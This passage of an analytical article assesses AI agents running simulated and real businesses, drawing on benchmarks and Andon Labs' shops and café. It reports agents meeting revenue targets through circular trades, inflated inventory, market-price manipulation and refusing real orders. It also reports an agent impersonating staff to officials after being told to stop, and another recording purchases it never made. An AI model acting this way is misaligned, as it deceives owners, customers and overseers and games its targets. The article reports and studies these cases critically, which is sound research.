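No agent cheated in these runs. Sugiura and colleagues then tested both roasters under pressure in a shorter, 30-day simulation. They told each one that it would be replaced unless it reached $20,000 in revenue, more than any model had made in that time without a target. They also said that profit was irrelevant and that the agent could choose its method.

GPT-6 Astra, running the first roaster, looked for a partner in a circular trade, in which each roaster would sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Neither would gain anything, but both could record $30,000 in revenue. When a second copy of Astra ran the rival roaster, the two made such a trade in all three runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro also agreed in all three, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but always refused, and told Astra that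 the revenue would have no real economic substance.

The researchers also tried a target for net income, which is harder to inflate because costs count against it. Two copies of Astra found a way to do it:

1. The first roaster sells the second a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. The coffee cost about $7, so the first roaster records a profit of $11,993.
2. The second roaster sells the first a similar kilogram at the same price and records a similar profit.
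3. Each roaster owes the other $12,000, so the debts cancel out. But each also owns a kilogram of coffee that its books value at $12,000, and the purchase won't count as a cost until the roaster uses or sells the coffee.

Roasting that kilogram would have turned it into a cost and wiped out the profit, so one of the roasters refused real orders from both retailers, telling them that roasting would be uneconomic.

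When Sugiura and colleagues had the simulator reduce overvalued stock to its market price at the end, the inflated trades became rare. The two copies of Astra then began to manipulate the market price itself. Including one sentence in the instructions that either forbade fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades.

The instructions strongly encouraged this behaviour, so it is weak evidence of what Astra would do in an ordinary company. But a model that has learned through reinforcement learning on programming tasks to look for whatever raises its score may do the same with a revenue target when it manages a company. In a real company, targets only roughly capture what the owners want. A manager who meets a revenue target by turning away customers has failed, though a simulation that scored only revenue would have recorded a success.

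### What a simulator rewards

Most of these simulations are based on Vending-Bench, by Andon Labs, a company that has since put agents in charge of physical shops too. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine, orders stock from suppliers and sets prices. In the original version, according to He and colleagues, every model eventually fell into a loop of errors from which it rarely recovered, and some threatened legal action. In the second version, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 in a year, over five runs.

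The four tests differ too much for their results to be compared directly:

| Test | Business | Length | Starting cash | Best model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Vending machine | 365 days | $500 | About $5,700 in cash, average of five runs |
| YC-Bench | Contract work | One year | $200,000 | $1.27 million in cash, average of three runs |
| CEO-Bench | Software subscriptions | 500 days | $1 million | $12.63 million in cash, best of three runs |
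| CoffeeBench | Coffee roaster | 90 days | $7,000 | $15,925 in net income, average of three runs |

Part of the difference is how soon a decision brings in money. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that has found good suppliers and products can restock and sell steadily. In CEO-Bench, even in Fable 5's best run, the bank balance fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days. The model had to pay for advertising and development long before the income arrived, so an agent that judged this strategy by the bank balance would have abandoned it.

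The simulated people can be a weakness too. According to The Decoder, a language model plays the supplier in Vending-Bench, and an agent can win better terms from it with promises that no real supplier would believe. A high score may then reflect skill at persuading an easily fooled chatbot. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using fixed formulas for nearly everything, including negotiations with large customers. But a customer who always follows the same equation is easier to work out with code than a real one, whose decisions may also depend on mood or personal ties.

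CEO-Bench counts only cash on the last day, so a company with loyal customers scores no higher than one with no customers and the same bank balance. Of the three models it ranks as successes, only Fable 5 still had a working business at the end. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both finished with no customers. Winding the company down may have been sensible under these rules, but the owner of a real software company would strongly object.

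The simulations also leave out much of the job of running a company. CEO-Bench represents the product as a single number for quality, so an agent can pay to improve the product but never has to think of a new one. It also omits fundraising, security and legal compliance. In YC-Bench, the agent can't hire or fire anyone. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model could do these parts of the job, which include some of the hardest.

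### Memory, tools and judgement

A model may also fail because of the software around it. CEO-Bench clears the agent's record of its actions at the start of every simulated week and keeps only its instructions and a file of notes. The researchers did this because existing open-source harnesses couldn't reliably manage the record of a 500-day run. An agent that forgets why it raised prices in March may misread the cancellations in April, even if its judgement is sound. But agents in CoffeeBench keep their whole history up to about a million tokens, then continue from a summary they write themselves.

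The choice of harness made a large difference in CEO-Bench. Fable 5 did worse inside Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse inside Codex, although each product is designed for its own company's models. Both agents took far fewer actions per simulated day. The researchers suspect that the products' built-in instructions, which are written for software engineering, caused this. A programming task ends when the program works, and an agent that expects its task to end may do too little in a company that needs attention every week.

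This weakens any claim that the low scores measure a fixed limit of the models, but it doesn't show that skill at programming implies skill at management. If a coding agent needs a different harness, different instructions and a special system of notes before it can run even a simulated company, its programming skill was not enough on its own.

The length of the simulation doesn't explain everything either. When the researchers cut it to 50 days and told the agents so, none of the models they tested made a profit. They conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even over a short period. That may be too harsh, because new customers may not repay the cost of attracting them within 50 days, and the researchers don't report how the rule-based program would have done. Difficulty also depends on the rivals, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did significantly better without them.

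### Newer and older models

CEO-Bench includes five pairs of older and newer models from the same series, and the newer one did better every time:

| Older model | Best run | Newer model | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $38,166 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $64,459 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Bankrupt on day 150 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 |
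| GLM 5.1 | Bankrupt on day 319 | GLM 5.2 | $54,327 |

If newer models were no better, they would do better in all five pairs by chance only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The size of the improvement is much less certain. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point but finished that run with $33,260, and its best run in the June results ended with more money than GPT-5.6 Sol has now. In three of the five pairs, the newer model still lost over 90% of the company's money.

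Success in one simulation is also a poor guide to success in another. GLM-5 came second in YC-Bench, but its successor GLM 5.1 went bankrupt in all three CEO-Bench runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Gemini 3 Flash in YC-Bench but better in CEO-Bench. With three runs per model, some of this is luck. But YC-Bench rewards recognising bad clients, while CEO-Bench rewards investing at the right time, and a model could be good at only one of these. If skill doesn't carry over reliably between simulated companies, there is little reason to expect programming skill to carry over reliably to running a real company.

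The published CEO-Bench results stop at Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two models that did far better than fixed rules in the coffee market.

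## Real shops and firms

Andon Labs, which makes Vending-Bench, has also put agents in charge of real businesses. These businesses' customers are people, who may haggle, cheat or not come in.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and email suppliers, but its emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs staff stocked the shop.

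Anthropic reports that the agent was good at finding suppliers, but the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get it free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to send payments to an account it had made up. The largest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others then asked for them too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

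The agent also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A snack that cost the shop $2 and was priced at $2.50 would sell for about $1.88 with the discount, so the shop would lose 12 cents on nearly every sale. When an employee questioned the discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

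Anthropic thinks better tools would have prevented many of these mistakes. It also suspects that the model was too ready to grant requests because it had been trained as a helpful assistant. If so, training that is useful in an assistant lost the shop money. Ivanov and colleagues suspected a similar problem, that training on code makes agents overconfident in business.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, compare prices in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It worked with two other agents, Clothius, which designed branded clothing and gifts, and Seymour Cash, which served as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

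One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research an item's price and delivery time before promising anything. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but made both more realistic. The chief executive, a second agent, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suggests that the business may have made money despite the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots, so one was a poor check on the other.

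The model, the tools and the instructions all changed during this phase, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model. The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

The agents still made serious mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract to supply onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids trading in onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

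Reporters at the Wall Street Journal did more damage when they got a machine of their own. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, the agent running it started with $1,000, and within days the reporters had talked it into cutting every price to zero and giving away a PlayStation and a live fish. It ended more than $1,000 in debt. Few shops have customers this determined to ruin them, but any shop open to the public will have some who try.

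### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a cheaper and faster Google model for speech. It decided to sell books, candles, games and prints, and people did the parts of the work that it couldn't or wasn't allowed to do:

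| Part of the business | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the brand; found painters and a furniture builder; ordered internet and security services | Signed the lease; helped with permits |
| Staff | Advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose two | Employed and paid them; reviewed and carried out a dismissal |
| Stock | Chose products and suppliers; set prices | Handled the goods |
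| Sales | Took orders over a corded phone and entered them on an iPad | Looked after the shop floor |

Luna interviewed applicants over video with its camera off, and didn't tell them it was an AI unless they asked. It then failed to schedule anyone for opening day, as SFist reports, though it persuaded one new employee to come in at the last minute. According to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, staffing lapses closed the shop for three days. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them for sale.

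Luna's first dismissal, in August, still depended on prompting from its owners. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop shut for hours. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds that Luna hurriedly recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

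The shop has not made a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

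The full loss is probably larger. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, gives the rent as $7,500 a month. Five months' rent would be $37,500, so a fall of $40,000 can hardly also cover the fittings, the stock and the model unless sales were much better than visitors describe. Andon Labs also pays the employees, whose wages may not appear in Luna's balance.

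Luna's estimate that the shop would break even on about $500 a day in sales looks too low for the same reason. If stock costs half the selling price, sales of $500 a day leave about $7,500 a month, which would pay only the rent.

Felix, one of the clerks, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it's "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Still, he calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when employees need time off.

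### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona that at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona read the lease, made a prioritized task list, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and internet, and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also found unusual ways to earn money. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, one customer paid $952 for 300 free coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café's revenue in its first two weeks was about $4,660, and these two payments made up over a quarter of that if both came in during that time.

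Mona was much worse at routine ordering. It missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. In 48 hours it placed ten separate orders with one supplier and wasted $106 on delivery. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in an Andon Labs employee's name, because it expected officials to answer a person faster. When people told it to stop, it used another employee's name.

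Many of the odd orders may have resulted from memory failures. In Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that once an old order drops out of the model's context, the agent forgets that it placed the order.

By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so the café's finances were better than they looked. If those costs included the $13,000 deposit listed among Mona's first tasks, the café may get some of it back.

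The November results are harder to excuse. Qahwa World estimated in *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) that the café had 50 to 80 customers a day in its early weeks. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and many days when running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

One reason may be that the café had almost nothing to eat. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that in the summer Mona noticed unsold pastries were being thrown away, and stopped ordering them and other fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. The article gets the café's opening month wrong, so its details should be read with some caution, but the mistake it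 describes is easy to understand.

Suppose the café buys 30 pastries a day at $1.50 each, sells 20 at $4 and throws away 10. It takes in $80, spends $45 and makes $35. The ten wasted pastries cost $15, and an agent that looks only at waste can save all of it by ordering nothing. But the café then loses the $35 and its profit on the coffee those 20 customers would have bought. Ordering 22 or 23 pastries would be better.

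### Single tasks and a whole business

Petersson described the agents' weakness at a Fortune conference, where another of the company's agents, Vendo, had been buying supplies for attendees. About 25 editors and reporters sent it requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson says in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that an agent with a single task is "really good", but one with a hundred tasks at once "gets a bit overwhelmed".

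Like the CEO-Bench results, this counts against the idea that running a company is just a set of such tasks. Luna could write an attendance policy and issue a warning, but for months it didn't use warnings to enforce the policy.

Better software that reliably kept the agent's rules and past orders in view would have reduced its trouble with late employees and duplicate deliveries. But poor memory doesn't explain the pastries. Mona had the information about what the café was throwing away and acted on it consistently. It misjudged how much waste was worth accepting to keep customers, which is a question of strategy. The $3 Coke Zero was a similar mistake, since a customer had just told the agent the relevant fact.

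Petersson also joked that nobody has found an API that would let a program control a coffee maker. He considers the vending machine the agents' best business, while the shop and café are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city officials. The reach premise therefore holds less well in a café than in CEO-Bench, where the agent could do everything in code.

### How much the losses prove

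Losses in the first months are a poor measure of any manager, because many shops run by people also struggle while they pay for fittings and stock before they have regular customers. Nobody gave a human manager $100,000 and similar premises, so we don't know whether a person would have done better with Luna's shop. The collapse of the café's sales is stronger evidence than its early losses, because the set-up costs were long past by November.

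The businesses are also few and closely related. Andon Labs helped run all of them and built the software around the agents, so a weakness in that software could have hurt every one. The agents did not always use the best models available. Luna, for example, was still using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August. In CEO-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 finished its best run with less than 4% of its starting money. The café has since moved to an OpenAI model, but it isn't clear whether it did so before or after Mona stopped buying pastries.

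Andon Labs' aims affect the results too. Its co-founder Axel Backlund told Good Morning America, in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that the goal is to understand how models behave, and the company describes the shops as experiments rather than commercial ventures. Some of the arrangements probably drive customers away. The SFGATE reporter wasn't allowed to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, from the clerk in front of him and had to order it from Luna by phone. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

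Other conditions help the agents. The shops get free publicity, and some people come only because an AI is in charge. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote after 13 days of trading, acknowledges this and adds that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease. Andon Labs also steps in when something goes wrong, which an ordinary owner might not be there to do.

### Profitable businesses and the people in them

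The vending business in Anthropic's offices is the clearest case of an AI-run business that has made a profit. Petersson claimed in June 2026 that people couldn't do much better at it. His claim that his company's agents run businesses without a human decision-maker is stronger than Anthropic's account of the profitable phase supports. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. The agent was given no way to pay for anything, so that a person would check every purchase. People also wrote the rule about researching prices, rewrote the instructions when the agents misbehaved, and rescued them from bad deals.

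The business is also very small. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's seven vending machines had taken in a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. Anthropic's account of the profits doesn't mention rent, wages or the cost of running the models. A business that doesn't have to pay these costs can show a profit on sales too low to keep an ordinary shop open.

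Petersson estimates that AI could run a vending machine company now, a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. He has a commercial interest in such forecasts, because Andon Labs has begun offering other companies Pion, an agent designed to run a business. Andon Labs' café was still losing money nearly seven months after it opened, which is a reason to doubt that AI will be able to run a large retailer in only two years.

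### More code without more business

At most companies that use AI heavily, including Anthropic, agents write much of the code but people still run the business. If skill at software led easily to commercial success, these companies should be producing more of what customers want. But in the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, code output grew far more than the number of releases, and releases don't necessarily lead to sales.

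The company that sells scheduling software to dentists can show how this might happen. The figures are invented:

1. The company's programmers used to finish ten changes a month and release all of them. With coding agents they finish 30.
2. Someone has to test each change, make sure it doesn't lose appointments and decide whether dentists need it. The people who do this have time for 13.
3. The 13 changes reach the customers. Some are useful, while others add buttons that nobody asked for.
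4. A dental practice needs only one scheduling program, and changing to another means moving all its records. No new practices sign up.

The programmers finish three times as many changes, but the company releases only 30% more and its sales have not changed. It was limited by how quickly it could check the changes, choose what to build and persuade people to switch to its product. Faster coding would have helped a company whose customers were waiting for a feature that its programmers had no time to write.

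Sales are an imperfect measure of what the extra code is worth, however. A company may use agents to write internal software that it never sells, or to fix faults for existing customers. New products also take time to find users. And if every company improves its software at once, total sales may stay the same even though any company that stopped improving would lose customers. Human managers also make the main decisions in these companies, so disappointing sales may reflect how they use agents as much as what the agents can do.
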